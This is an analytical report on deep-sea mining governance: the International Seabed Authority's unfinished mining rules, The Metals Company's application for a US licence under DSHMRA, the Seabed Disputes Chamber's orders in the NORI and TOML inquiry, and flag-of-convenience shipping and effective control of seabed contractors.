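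China, Japan, Uganda and Nauru are among those pressing for the rules. Japan thinks UNCLOS clearly requires them and wants legal certainty for contractors. Uganda said the rules are meant to enable mining and should not put it off indefinitely. China thinks agreeing on the rules would be the most effective response to states that license mining on their own. Nauru argues that a moratorium has no basis in UNCLOS and that precaution does not justify an indefinite ban.

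Nauru's legal objection matters less because supporters of a pause do not need the Authority to declare one. The Council repeated in July that nobody should mine commercially without rules, so any Council member can prolong the delay by withholding its agreement to them. The delay only restrains companies that stay within the Authority's system. China reasonably argues that finished rules would give companies a reason to stay, but a company that expects cheaper or faster approval elsewhere might leave anyway.

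Contractors collect much of the data on their sites, but they are cutting back on exploration because they do not know when they will be able to mine. A long pause could therefore reduce the research that is supposed to justify ending it, unless governments pay for more of that research. Rushing the rules is also risky, because a mining contract could lock in weak conditions for many years. States have not agreed when the first full review of the rules should take place, or whether a mining plan must change when the environmental plan for its region changes.

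### The text after July 2026

The Council ended its July session without adopting the rules and asked for another road map. Its decision of 24 July required the secretariat to share a draft by 31 October and gives members until 31 December to comment (International Seabed Authority, 2026). The secretariat must also produce a more streamlined negotiating text at least six weeks before the Council meets on 8 March 2027. A working group will look for ways to avoid going through the text line by line again. The decision does not set a date for adopting the rules.

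The rules had still not been adopted in October, when Mathlouthi (2026), in *The plume carries no flag*, examined which environmental duties bind countries that mine outside the Authority. In November, MiningMX's *Deep-sea mining sparks fierce global debate ahead of COP31* (2026) reported that states were pressing for a ban before that year's UN climate summit. Adoption in March 2027 looks very unlikely, because the Commission says the standard on environmental thresholds should be ready when the Council adopts the rules, and it expects to make its recommendations on the thresholds only during the 2027 session.

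## How did a contractor's parent company come to seek a United States licence?

The Metals Company (TMC), the parent of NORI and TOML, turned to the United States because the Authority still had no rules for commercial mining, while an American law from 1980 already allowed a federal agency to license it. TMC's American subsidiary applied in April 2025. By mid-November 2026 the agency had certified one of TMC's applications, meaning it found the company eligible, but had not given TMC a licence or permit.

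### The two-year rule

In 1994, governments rewrote much of Part XI of UNCLOS in a separate agreement, largely to win over industrialized countries that had refused to join. Under the agreement, if a company intends to apply for a mining contract, its state can ask the Council to complete its mining rules within two years. If the Council misses the deadline and an application is pending, it must still "consider and provisionally approve" the plan of work, based on UNCLOS and any rules it has adopted provisionally.

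Nauru made this request for NORI in June 2021. The request took effect on 9 July, so the Council had until 9 July 2023 but missed the deadline.

States disagreed about what would happen if NORI now applied. The provision's literal wording seems to oblige the Council to approve any plan it receives. But considering a plan would serve little purpose if the Council could not reject it, and UNCLOS separately requires the Authority to protect the marine environment.

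The Council did not settle the question. It decided later in July 2023 that nobody should mine commercially until the rules were in place. If an application arrived before then, the Council would decide at its next meeting, as a priority, how to deal with it. NORI was therefore free to apply, but it could not know what procedure or environmental standards it would face. TMC nevertheless told investors that NORI would apply on 27 June 2025.

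### TMC changes course

On 27 March 2025, three months before that date, TMC announced that it would seek permission under American law instead. The Authority's Secretary-General told the Council, which was then meeting in Kingston, that she was deeply concerned and that mining with only one country's permission would violate international law.

On 24 April, President Trump signed Executive Order 14285, which made American leadership in seabed minerals a policy goal and directed agencies to speed up permits. Five days later, TMC's subsidiary, The Metals Company USA, applied to NOAA, which also licenses private satellite cameras.

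The blog post *Are UNCLOS States Parties Ready to Meet their Obligation to Ensure* describes unilateral mining, meaning mining that one state permits without the Authority, as a possibility that states had seemingly abandoned in the 1990s. Congress had passed the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act (DSHMRA) in 1980 as an interim measure until a treaty regulated the seabed, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026). The United States never joined the treaty that followed, so the act stayed in force.

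### How DSHMRA works

An American citizen or company needs an exploration licence to survey the seabed and test equipment, and a commercial recovery permit to mine for sale. The Act covers only nodules, so NOAA cannot license the mining of sulphides or crusts.

NOAA first looks at the applicant. Before certifying an application, it must assess the company's finances and technology and whether its plan is adequate, as WorkBoat explains. It then has to decide whether the activity itself is acceptable. The project must not:

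- interfere unreasonably with other countries' freedoms on the high seas
- conflict with treaties that bind the United States
- create a situation likely to lead to armed conflict
- be likely to cause significant environmental harm
- pose an excessive danger to life or property at sea

NOAA checks that the application is complete, publishes it and gives the public at least 60 days to comment. The Federal Trade Commission and the Attorney General have 90 days to make recommendations. After certification, NOAA has 180 days, or longer for good cause, to publish draft conditions and a draft environmental impact statement, according to the Environmental Law Institute. It must complete the final statement before it issues a licence or permit. Under the older, two-step procedure, NOAA has another 180 days for that final stage, according to the institute's guide. If the same limit applies to TMC's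 mining application and NOAA certifies it in mid-December 2026, the final decision could come as late as December 2027.

A sponsoring state can always refuse a company, but NOAA has less freedom to do so. A valid exploration licence entitles its holder to a mining permit if the holder is otherwise eligible. NOAA concludes in *Deep Seabed Mining* (2026), the final version of its new application rule, that it has no discretion to refuse such a company. Its power to refuse therefore depends largely on how strictly it applies the eligibility tests. After issuing a permit, NOAA can change its conditions to protect the environment, or suspend work immediately to prevent significant harm.

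An American licence also protects its holder against fewer rivals than a contract with the Authority does. NOAA gives priority to whoever first files a substantially compliant application, but that priority binds only people subject to American law. In the 1980s, several other Western countries had similar laws and agreed to respect each other's licences. A commenter on NOAA's rule pointed out that licensees can no longer rely on this arrangement. If Corrin Minerals, the invented contractor, had a contract with the Authority for a site, an American permit for that site would not oblige Corrin to leave.

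### One application instead of two

NOAA's regulations used to require a company to hold an exploration licence before it applied for a permit. In July 2025 NOAA proposed a rule letting companies apply for both at once, and it adopted the rule on 21 January 2026, with immediate effect. TMC filed a combined application within a day and raised the area it expected to mine to 65,000 square kilometres, according to a company announcement that Greenpeace cites.

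About 99% of the 24,441 comments NOAA received opposed the proposal or seabed mining in general, although most were copies of a few letters. In the more detailed objections, critics argued that Congress wanted exploration to come first because it supplies the evidence needed to judge a mining plan. NOAA replied that the Act itself does not require a company to hold an exploration licence before applying for a mining permit, that Congress told it to run review periods concurrently where practicable, and that companies can still apply in two steps.

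NOAA's argument from the wording is reasonable, but its environmental evidence is weaker. It reasoned that decades of mapping and research, including the industry's own exploration, would provide a "robust environmental baseline". But in a September 2025 letter, reprinted in the Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Permit Applications and Consultation Requests* (2026), NOAA's own fisheries service had called baseline data in the region "extremely limited" and warned of significant gaps in knowledge about mining's effects. TMC had collected baseline data for only part of one of its two areas and still had to do the baseline study for the other.

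The service supported certification anyway, because it had found no compliance problems in the applications. This is consistent, since certification comes before the full environmental review. But much is left to assess in that review, particularly for a company that wants permission to mine immediately. NOAA has said that some projects may need a second impact statement and that it will decide case by case.

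### Where the applications stand

TMC has two applications for separate parts of the Clarion-Clipperton Zone. Application A covers exploration and mining, and application B covers only exploration. The dates in the table come from NOAA's notices and letters, Ocean Mining Intel's *NOAA Publishes TMC USA Consolidated Application for Nodule Recovery*, and TMC.

| Stage | Application A: exploration and mining | Application B: exploration only |
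|---|---|---|
| **Current version filed** | 19 March 2026 | July 2025 |
| **NOAA finds it complete** | 28 April 2026 | By December 2025 |
| **Public notice** | 19 August 2026 | 23 December 2025 |
| **Certification** | Decision expected by mid-December 2026 | 26 May 2026 |
| **Environmental review** | Final review follows certification | Required before any licence |
| **Licence or permit** | Not issued | Not issued |

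These stages do not give TMC permission to mine. In mid-December, NOAA will decide only whether to certify application A, according to Hupp's (2026) summary of TMC's earnings call, *TMC the metals (NASDAQ:TMC) Announces Quarterly Earnings Results, Hits Expectations*. Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026) instead describes the decision as one on the licence and permit. Certification would start the final environmental review and further public comment. TMC had hoped for an earlier decision, though it said NOAA had not identified any deficiencies.

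The financial test may be more than a formality for TMC. It reported $123 million of available funds in November 2026, and its operations used $19.4 million of cash in the third quarter. TMC and Allseas, its offshore partner, have cut their estimate of the cost of starting production from about $800 million to $300 million, which they would share. Unless Allseas pays well over half, TMC will probably have to raise more money. TMC's shares traded at about $2.30 on 12 November, less than half the $4.72 a share that Nauru would have to pay under its warrant.

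Other companies are following TMC. In March 2026, Deep Sea Minerals, based in Vancouver, applied through an American subsidiary for a licence to explore an area that could reach 150,000 square kilometres. Schuler (2026), in *NOAA Advances Deep Sea Minerals Application in Latest U.S. Seabed Mining Move*, reports that NOAA found the application substantially compliant, but notes that this is not approval. American Metal Resources and SeaX have also applied to explore.

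### The lawsuit over certification

On 30 September 2026, the Conservation Council for Hawaiʻi and the Center for Biological Diversity sued NOAA for certifying a TMC exploration application. The application must be B, the only TMC application NOAA had certified. The groups argue that NOAA broke the Act's rules on public participation by withholding relevant materials, including environmental studies and information on whether TMC meets the legal requirements for a licence.

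NOAA did publish a version of application B with personal and commercially confidential information removed. The Act lets interested people examine the materials relevant to an application, so the dispute seems to be about what counts as "relevant". In *Deep Seabed Mining* (2026), the August notice for application A, NOAA decided that the relevant material was the application itself. The groups want to see more of the evidence behind it.

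The groups have a good practical point, because the public can hardly comment usefully on a company's finances or environmental studies without seeing them, although NOAA also has to protect genuine trade secrets. If the groups win, NOAA might have to publish more and repeat the certification of application B, and the same objection would apply to its handling of application A. But the Center for Biological Diversity presents the case as one about procedure, and a victory would delay TMC without deciding whether the United States may license seabed mining under international law.

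### May a state outside UNCLOS mine the Area?

The United States is not a party to UNCLOS, so any rule that forbids it to license mining in the Area must come from another source, most plausibly customary law.

In its response to comments on the new rule, the American government accepts that the parts of UNCLOS on traditional uses of the ocean, such as navigation, reflect customary law, but it does not accept that Part XI or the 1994 agreement does. DSHMRA treats seabed mining as a freedom of the high seas, which each country may exercise with reasonable regard for the interests of others. The Act also disclaims any American sovereignty over the seabed, so the government can argue that it is only regulating its own citizens and not appropriating anything.

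The Authority holds that the minerals belong to humankind and that no state may take them alone. Völkerrechtsblog's *A New Liability Frontier* describes the argument that unilateral mining violates the principle of common heritage, which includes a ban on appropriation, and discusses whether the United States could be liable for it. Those who think the principle binds everyone can point to the Authority's 172 members. They can also cite a 1970 UN General Assembly declaration, which the United States supported, that the deep seabed is the common heritage of mankind and that an international regime should govern its resources.

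The number of members does not by itself establish a customary rule, because custom depends on what states accept as law. When almost all countries have promised in a treaty not to mine alone, their restraint does not show that they would feel bound without the treaty. *UNCLOS Articles 137 and 139* makes this argument about Article 137, which bans appropriation of the Area. It finds that the article was a new, negotiated rule when states adopted it, and that there is little evidence states now regard it as binding on countries that have not consented. Even if such a custom exists, the United States could argue that it has objected since 1980, while the rule was still forming. International law generally allows a persistent objector to stay outside a new customary rule, though the American vote in 1970 makes this harder to claim.

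On the evidence so far, it would be difficult to show that the United States must go through the Authority. Even so, mining is not necessarily a freedom like any other. Fish stocks can recover if crews leave enough fish, but nodules take millions of years to grow, so a miner permanently deprives everyone else of what it collects. The idea of reasonable regard was developed for uses of the sea that countries can mostly share.

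TMC's claims make this problem worse because they overlap by about 80,000 square kilometres with sites reserved for the Authority or developing countries. TMC can reply that its subsidiary NORI already explores part of this seabed under Nauru's sponsorship, so mining there under an American permit would not displace a rival. But developing countries as a group also have an interest in those sites, and under that permit their share would depend on any private payments TMC had agreed to make.

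### Pollution duties without the treaty

Mathlouthi (2026) examines which duties to prevent pollution bind a country that mines the Area without joining UNCLOS, rather than who owns the nodules.

His argument depends on separating Part XI, which allocates the minerals, from Part XII, which protects the marine environment. He argues that a country can reject Part XI and still owe the main environmental duties under customary law. It must prevent pollution, exercise due diligence over its companies and assess the environmental impact before they begin. His evidence includes the United States' past conduct and its obligations under the 1958 Convention on the High Seas, which it did join. The International Court of Justice's 2025 climate opinion also supports him, because the Court treated the prevention of significant environmental harm as a duty of all states.

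Article 209(2) of UNCLOS requires parties to make their national rules on seabed mining at least as effective as the international ones. Mathlouthi accepts that this does not bind the United States as a treaty duty, but he would use it as evidence of what a diligent government does. He concludes that this benchmark is "thinner than claimed but not empty", because the exploitation regulations are unfinished and provide only a partial international standard to compare American conditions with.

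Mathlouthi also argues that licensing by area cannot contain the damage. A mining collector stirs up a plume of sediment that can drift beyond the licensed area. Hupp reports that TMC cites new modelling in which most of the sediment settles within 10 metres of the collector's tracks and plumes disperse within two to five days after work stops. If that holds at commercial scale, harm to neighbouring sites may be smaller than Mathlouthi's argument suggests. But TMC is using this prediction to support its own application, and only monitoring during mining can test it properly.

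This argument is probably the most useful for other governments, because it does not depend on resolving the dispute over common heritage. It would not make American licensing unlawful in itself, and NOAA's mandatory impact statement could satisfy part of the duty if it is thorough enough. However, a licence issued despite the gaps the fisheries service found would be easier to challenge. Leaving the Authority's system would also concentrate responsibility on the United States, since no sponsor or international regulator would share the work of supervision.

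The Authority may ask the Seabed Disputes Chamber for an advisory opinion. Antsygina explains in *The ISA’s Proposed Advisory Opinion and the Obligations of State Parties* that the Secretary-General submitted a proposal to do so to the Assembly's 2026 session. The proposal names no country, but American licensing plainly prompted it. Mathlouthi notes that the Council could also request an opinion on its own initiative.

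An advisory opinion would not bind the United States, but it could affect the countries TMC needs as partners. TMC is considering a Japanese plant, run by PAMCO, to process its first nodules if its planned American facility in Brownsville is not ready. Japan's government plans to finance up to half of the changes the plant needs. Japan is a party to UNCLOS, and Article 137 forbids recognition of rights to minerals acquired outside Part XI. If the Chamber said that a party may not help to process such minerals, TMC might have to find another plant even if NOAA grants its permit.

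## Can the Authority discipline a contractor for what its parent company does?

The Authority has no power over TMC's American subsidiary, but it has contracts with two of TMC's other subsidiaries, NORI and TOML. It can probably punish them if they help the American subsidiary mine outside UNCLOS, but punishing them only because they have the same parent would be much harder to justify. An inquiry that began in July 2025 was supposed to find out what the two companies had done, but it soon turned into a court case about how the Authority runs its inquiries.

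### Three questions for NORI

On 21 July 2025, about three months after TMC applied for its American licence, the Council asked the Secretary-General to demand more information from contractors at risk of breaking their contracts. It also urged the Legal and Technical Commission to pay attention to "direct or indirect actions" that might breach a contractor's duty to stay within the UNCLOS system.

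The standard exploration contract gives the Authority some basis for this. The International Seabed Authority (2026) set out the relevant clauses when it defended the inquiry in court. A contractor must supply any extra information that the Secretary-General reasonably requires, follow Part XI and accept the Authority's control. Neither the contractor nor its employees, agents, subcontractors or anyone else working for it in its operations under the contract may engage, "directly or indirectly", in transactions that the applicable law prohibits.

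The Secretary-General wrote to all 21 contractors in January 2026, and every one replied that nothing had put it at risk of non-compliance. NORI and TOML also called the inquiry unlawful. NORI argued that UNCLOS does not let the Secretary-General actively supervise contractors and that the Council could not delegate that power to her. The Commission found no basis for these objections. NORI's argument looks weak, because its own contract lets the Secretary-General ask for information, and the Commission, rather than the Secretary-General, assessed the answers.

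In March the Commission reported that it had identified two contractors to question further about possible non-compliance. It did not name them, but a footnote linked to TMC's application on NOAA's website and cited the sections on NORI, TOML and their sponsors. The Authority says the footnote was about sponsoring states' agreements, but a reader who followed the link could easily have guessed which contractors the Commission meant.

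The Secretary-General told NORI and TOML in private letters on 16 March. She passed on three questions from the Commission, which in NORI's case were:

1. Has NORI directly or indirectly done anything, or does it plan to, that may contribute to the appropriation of part of the Area outside UNCLOS?
2. Has it done or planned anything inconsistent with its exclusive rights in its contract area?
3. Does any of this include sharing data from its exploration work with anyone outside the contract?

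Three days later the Council said identifying a contractor was a preliminary step, not a finding against it. It told the Commission to ensure "due process, transparency and fairness at every stage". It also wanted the sponsoring states to explain how they would make the companies comply.

NORI had until 31 May to answer. In April it asked the Commission what procedure it was following and what the legal basis for the questions was. The chair replied that the Commission was not in session and that she could not speak for it on her own. NORI could reasonably complain that it had to answer a month before the Commission was due to meet and could explain the questions. But it hardly needed a legal explanation to say whether it had shared its data.

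### The first cases against the Authority

Neither company answered the questions. On 5 June 2026 they brought Cases 34 and 35 against the Authority before the Seabed Disputes Chamber. These were the first contentious cases for the Chamber, which had previously only given advice.

NORI argued that the Authority had singled it out without telling it the case against it, according to the order in NORI's case, ITLOS's *Case Concerning an Inquiry by the International Seabed Authority* (2026). NORI thought the Commission should have met the standards of its 2024 procedure for underperforming contractors, which lets them respond before the Commission names them. NORI also feared that the inquiry would affect its application to extend its contract, which was due to expire on 22 July. The companies did not ask the Chamber to declare that they had kept to their contracts.

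The Authority replied that the case was premature, because it had only sent some questions and had decided nothing. It said the 2024 procedure did not apply, because that procedure starts with problems in a contractor's annual report. It had also offered the companies talks and a later deadline of 5 July, but they turned down the talks.

Nauru took part in the hearing over the Authority's objection and supported NORI's complaint about due process. The Chamber confirmed that a sponsoring state is entitled to do this. But Nauru also has to help the Authority control NORI, and it stands to receive large payments if the American-licensed mining goes ahead. Both Nauru and Tonga have seats on the Council, which would decide on any penalty.

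The litigation nearly stopped the Commission from considering NORI's extension. On 29 June, at NORI's request, the Chamber's president called on both sides to avoid any step that might undermine the coming order. The Authority's lawyers read this so broadly that, about three weeks before the contract expired, they advised the Commission to stop considering the extension. NORI then had to ask the Chamber to confirm that the Authority could still consider it. On 7 July, the Commission decided to go ahead anyway.

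### What the Chamber ordered

The Chamber unanimously issued two nearly identical orders on 18 July. They are provisional measures, which protect the parties' rights until the final judgment. The Chamber therefore only had to decide whether it appeared to have jurisdiction, whether the companies' rights were plausible, and whether those rights might be irreparably harmed in the meantime.

The main obstacle was Article 189 of UNCLOS, which bars the Chamber from reviewing how the Authority uses its discretion or ruling its rules invalid. The Chamber held that due process is separate from discretion, because the Authority cannot choose whether to be fair. If the Authority investigated Corrin Minerals, the invented contractor, the Chamber could decide whether Corrin knew what it was accused of and had enough time to reply, but not whether it deserved investigation. *Before Exploitation Begins*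 (Hong, 2026) summarizes the rule as barring the Chamber from substituting its own discretion for the Authority's, but not from reviewing the Authority's procedure.

That line may be hard to maintain. Rozas Porras (2026), in *Can a Private Company Litigate the Common Heritage of Mankind?*, points out that each new requirement of fair procedure leaves the regulator less discretion. If Corrin could demand all the Commission's evidence before answering any questions, it could stall an inquiry for years. The Chamber reduced this danger by relying mainly on the Council's own instruction to be fair and on the Authority's existing documents, so that, as Rozas Porras says, it held the Authority to what it had already said.

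The Chamber found it plausible that NORI had a right to due process, which the Authority had not denied. The Chamber also found a real and imminent risk to that right. The Authority had promised fairness only in general terms and still had not explained its questions. If a company loses its chance to influence a decision, money paid afterwards may not make up for the loss.

| What NORI asked for | What the Chamber ordered |
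|---|---|
| Suspend the inquiry and take no further steps in it | The inquiry may continue, but the Authority must follow due process and explain its procedures and questions |
| Publish or use no findings before the final judgment | No such ban |
| Keep the inquiry from affecting NORI's contract extension | The Authority must follow its rules and due process in the extension procedure too |
| Stop the Authority from aggravating the dispute | Both sides must cooperate and avoid aggravating it |

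NORI has to engage constructively with the Authority so that it can answer the questions within a reasonable time. The Chamber also refused to make the companies pay the Authority's costs. It told both sides to report by 31 August on how they were complying.

### Both sides claim success

The Chamber found only that NORI's and TOML's rights to due process were plausible. The Metals Company's *TMC Welcomes Unanimous Decisions* (2026) reports this correctly in its main text, but its opening summary says the judges "concluded" that the companies have these rights. This exaggeration matters little, because the Authority accepted that the companies had such rights. The release is more misleading in leaving out that the Chamber refused the companies' main request, which was to suspend the inquiry.

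In its statement, the International Seabed Authority stressed that the inquiry "remains in effect" and that the orders do not prejudge the merits. Both points are correct, but the statement omits the risk the Chamber found and the duty to explain the questions. The Chamber also reasoned that the Authority must give the companies more clarity before it takes additional steps. The inquiry therefore remains open, but it cannot properly proceed until the Commission has explained itself.

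Antsygina, in *The Order That Changed More Than It Granted*, says the companies won the first round. That seems right on the legal arguments, since the Authority lost on jurisdiction, plausibility and urgency, although it kept the power it most needed. Louisa Casson of Greenpeace called the litigation a "distraction tactic" to draw attention away from TMC's American plans. Antsygina thinks this is only partly true. A unanimous order suggests that the complaint had substance, but the case also helps TMC present itself as the victim of an unfair regulator.

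### The Council extends NORI's contract

On 20 July, two days after the orders, the Council extended NORI's contract for five years, as the Commission had recommended. Many governments said for the record that this did not clear the company. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports that France, Germany, Spain and four other European states said the extension did not limit what the Authority could do about the inquiry's findings. Brazil said the extension was "no pronouncement whatsoever" on compliance. The African Group said it neither resolved the inquiry nor proved that NORI had done anything wrong.

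These reservations make it harder for NORI to argue later that the Council has accepted its conduct, but they add no conditions to the contract. A refusal so soon after the orders would have been risky, because the inquiry had found no breach and the Authority had formally promised the Chamber to keep the two procedures separate.

On 24 July the Council gave the Commission until the end of the second part of the 2027 session to provide the information the Chamber had ordered. If the Commission uses all that time, NORI and TOML could wait about a year for an explanation of three questions, and any finding would come after that. NOAA expects to decide much sooner, by mid-December 2026, whether to certify TMC's mining application. The Commission does not appear to have published any findings since July.

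TOML may reach a deadline sooner, since Antsygina notes that its contract expires on 11 January 2027 and the Council does not meet again until March. NORI had argued that, under the Council's rules, a contract continues until the Council can consider its extension. In July, the Authority's lawyers took the view that NORI's contract would expire if the Commission did not act in time. NORI no longer needed its argument once its contract was extended, but TOML may need it.

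### Does a sister company's mining put the contractor in breach?

Suppose Corrin's parent sets up another subsidiary, Corrin West, in state G, which is not a party to UNCLOS. State G licenses Corrin West to mine in the Area. Corrin continues to explore under its contract with the Authority.

Corrin's best defence is that it is a separate legal person. Lawyers call this the Salomon principle, after an English case of 1897. Corrin signed the contract, but its parent and Corrin West did not. Corrin doesn't own or control Corrin West, and it has even less power over their parent. The contract covers people who work for Corrin on the contracted operations, and Corrin West works on its own project. Investors also rely on the separation between companies when they decide how much to risk in each one. The Authority could have written a contract that bound the whole corporate group if it had wanted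 to.

The opposing argument is that the companies are separate only on paper, because one parent owns them both, decides which permit to pursue and collects the profits. On this view, the law should treat them as a single economic unit, as European competition law can when it fines a parent company for its subsidiary's cartel. EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026) cites an earlier discussion of this "economic unity theory" and the Authority's power to refuse extensions. Under UNCLOS, a company's separate legal identity is not always decisive, since effective control helps to determine which states must sponsor it. Without some rule that treats the companies as one unit, a parent could hold a site under UNCLOS through one subsidiary and mine outside the UNCLOS system through another.

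The duty of good faith supports the same conclusion. In its July order, the Chamber said that a contractor has no independent title to the minerals and that its right to explore is inseparable from the UNCLOS system. It would be odd for a company to rely on that system to keep rivals off its site while helping to undermine the system.

Economic unity is still a weak basis for a penalty if Corrin has done nothing itself. The Commission has said that contractors should know in advance what penalties they may face, but it is not clear from the clauses the Authority cited that Corrin could lose its contract over a sister company's project. The Authority has a much stronger case if Corrin gives its seabed surveys to Corrin West or agrees to let Corrin West mine its site, because the Authority can then punish Corrin for its own conduct without having to treat the two companies as one.

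The Commission's questions to NORI are mostly about conduct of this kind, and there is already some evidence:

- **Data.** Greenpeace told the Council that data NORI collected under its contract had directly informed the American applications. TMC might answer that a parent may use research it paid for, so the result would depend on what the contract says about data.
- **The site.** TMC's American application says that the area it wants overlaps with parts of NORI's and TOML's contract areas. If NORI agreed to let its sister company mine there, it would be hard to reconcile with exploring the same seabed under the Authority's control.
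- **The sponsorship agreement.** NORI itself signed the 2025 agreement in which Nauru promised not to oppose the American application, and NORI will pay Nauru if mining begins under an American permit. This is probably the best evidence of indirect involvement, though signing it is not the same as appropriating minerals, and nobody has yet mined under American law.

The pending cases may not settle this question. Antsygina expects the final judgment to determine whether the Authority can discipline a contractor that keeps a second option outside UNCLOS. She quotes a declaration by Judge Kittichaisaree, who thinks the Chamber may then decide whether the companies have misused "the doctrine of separate legal personality". But NORI told the Chamber that the dispute was not about whether it had broken its contract, and under Article 189 the Chamber cannot assess compliance in the Authority's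 place. The judges might face the question more directly if the Council penalized NORI and NORI challenged the penalty.

The Authority can suspend or terminate a contract for serious, persistent and wilful violations of its fundamental terms or of the seabed rules, and this is the ground most likely to matter here. One transfer of data might not meet that standard. A violation could be easier to prove if NORI kept refusing to answer after the Commission had explained its questions, because the contract plainly requires it to supply information.

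Termination would hurt TMC by removing its fallback in case the American route failed. The Authority could also offer the site to another company, and an American permit would not oblige a foreign rival to stay away. But after ending both contracts, the Authority would have no other contract through which to control any part of TMC.

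## Do companies choose the most lenient state?

Some companies choose the most lenient state, but most that look for a flag or a sponsor abroad probably have other reasons. Shipowners can save money, and seabed miners can reach sites that UNCLOS reserves for developing countries. The clearest evidence of a search for weak rules comes from a small group of badly maintained ships. A few companies have claimed satellite frequencies through small states, but that does not show they were avoiding regulation.

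### Ships under foreign flags

A ship has the nationality of the state whose flag it flies, and that state must regulate it wherever it sails. Open registers accept foreign-owned ships with few conditions. The three largest belong to Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands. In January 2026 their ships could carry 447, 350 and 318 million tons respectively, according to UNCTAD's *Maritime and other transport* (2026). Together they made up about 45% of the world fleet's capacity.

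Greek companies own more shipping capacity than those of any other country, but only 789 ships fly the Greek flag, while about 5,400 fly Liberia's, according to ISL's *Over 55% of the global merchant fleet sails under an open flag*. Open registers typically let owners hire cheaper foreign crews and pay little tax, so an owner can have good reasons to use one without wanting to run an unsafe ship.

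UNCLOS requires a "genuine link" between a ship and its flag state but does not define the term. A 1986 convention was meant to define it, but needed 40 parties to enter into force and had only 15 by 2023. Courts have not defined it either. In a 1999 case about the tanker *Saiga*, ITLOS said the requirement exists to make flag states carry out their duties, not to give other states grounds for challenging a ship's registration.

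ITLOS took a similar approach in 2014 to the *Virginia G*, a Panamanian-flagged tanker with Spanish owners. Guinea-Bissau argued that a genuine link required Panama to control the owners too. The Tribunal did not address this objection, according to the International Seabed Authority's discussion paper *Effective Control* (2023). The Tribunal found a genuine link because Panamanian law required safety documents and annual inspections, and nothing suggested that Panama had failed to exercise control.

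The courts' caution is understandable. If any government could disregard a registration because it thought the link between ship and state too weak, a ship could lose its nationality mid-voyage, and no state would be responsible for it. But this caution also lets owners choose almost any flag.

### How ports catch bad ships

Port inspections partly make up for weak oversight by flag states. A government can inspect foreign ships that visit its ports and detain a dangerous one until the owner repairs it. Canada and most European coastal states coordinate their inspections under the Paris Memorandum of Understanding (Paris MoU). In 2025 they carried out 16,474 inspections, detained ships 688 times and banned 19 ships from the region's ports, according to the Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

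The organization also ranks flags on white, grey and black lists, based on three years of detentions. The table gives results for some flags, with rates calculated from the lists that apply from July 2026 (Paris MoU 2026).

| Flag | Inspections, 2023–2025 | Detentions | Detention rate | List |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Liberia** | 6,319 | 276 | 4.4% | White |
| **Panama** | 5,731 | 338 | 5.9% | White |
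| **Marshall Islands** | 5,166 | 167 | 3.2% | White |
| **Malta** | 3,637 | 101 | 2.8% | White |
| **Norway** | 1,742 | 23 | 1.3% | White |
| **United Kingdom** | 696 | 19 | 2.7% | White |
| **Greece** | 544 | 15 | 2.8% | White |
| **Comoros** | 254 | 59 | 23.2% | Black |
| **Tanzania** | 205 | 59 | 28.8% | Black |
| **Cameroon** | 138 | 44 | 31.9% | Black |

The average for all flags was about 4%. The three largest open registers have a combined rate of 4.5%, slightly worse than average but far from the worst. Malta, also an open register, does about as well as Greece. If most owners were looking for the weakest safety rules, they would register in Cameroon or the Comoros, and very few do. The ten flags on the black list account for roughly 5% of inspections but 20% of detentions.

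The black list is fairly good evidence that a minority of owners choose the most lenient state. These figures do not prove that a bad flag makes a ship unsafe. Inspectors concentrate on ships they consider risky, and an owner with an old, neglected ship may choose a lenient register because a better one would refuse it, but that owner would still be choosing the most lenient state.

Inspection also gives registers a reason to improve. Ships can qualify as low-risk, and so face fewer inspections, only if their flag is on the white list. Responsible owners therefore lose time and money if their register admits too many bad ships. The Maritime Executive reports that Panama regained its place on the white list partly by screening ships more strictly before registering them. Panama's fleet lost about 5% of its tonnage over the same period, which may have been partly due to the stricter screening.

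However, inspectors can only check ships that come into port. The Paris MoU warns that substandard ships increasingly pass through its members' coastal waters without stopping. Other ships falsely claim a flag, sometimes from a fraudulent register. The International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, heard of 529 ships under false flags in one year, according to PortCalls' *IMO Legal Committee approves new ship registration guidelines*. In April 2026 the agency's legal committee approved guidelines on checking ships before registering them, but there is still no binding international framework for registration.

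### Who controls a seabed contractor?

In 2011, the Chamber warned of the same danger on the seabed, where states could become sponsors "of convenience". UNCLOS guards against this through the concept of effective control, which determines whether a contractor needs a second sponsor. The concept also limits access to the reserved sites, because a company can apply for one only if developing states both sponsor and effectively control it.

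UNCLOS does not define effective control. On one reading, a state controls any company incorporated there because it can regulate that company. The International Seabed Authority's secretariat supported this reading in *Analysis of regulation 11.2 of the Regulations on Prospecting and Exploration* (2014). It said that incorporation, together with the sponsoring state's promises, seemed to be enough, even if a foreign parent dominated the company commercially and financially. In practice the Authority has so far accepted registration alone, according to *Effective control and state sponsorship in deep seabed mining* (2024).

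On the rival, economic reading, control depends on who owns, finances and manages the company. The International Seabed Authority's *Briefing paper on Effective Control* (2024) lists possible evidence, such as a majority shareholding, the source of the project's funding and the right to elect the board. If Corrin Minerals, the invented contractor, is incorporated in state C but investors from state D choose its directors, state C controls it on the regulatory reading and state D on the economic one.

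The best argument for the regulatory reading is consistency. ITLOS looked at Panama's regulation of the *Virginia G* rather than at its Spanish owners, and the International Seabed Authority paper predicts the same approach to seabed companies. But the *Virginia G* case concerned whether a flag state was doing its own duty, while the seabed rule concerns whether a second state should be involved. If incorporation always determined which state has effective control of a company, Corrin could never be under the effective control of state D, and the rule requiring a second sponsor would have almost no purpose.

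Article 153 requires nationality *or* effective control, so foreign ownership would not disqualify Corrin from an ordinary site, though foreign control could exclude it from a reserved one. Supporters of the economic reading sometimes also overstate this requirement. Currie (2023), in *Submission on Effective Control*, written for the Deep Sea Conservation Coalition, says that a sponsoring state or its nationals must effectively control every private contractor.

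### Whose companies do small states sponsor?

Several companies with small-state sponsors have foreign owners or depend on foreign partners. NORI and TOML belong to TMC, and Blue Minerals Jamaica has a Swiss parent. Kiribati and the Cook Islands sponsor their own state-owned companies, but these have relied on outside partners for money and technology. But most of the Authority's contractors are states or state-owned enterprises, so the problem concerns a minority of them.

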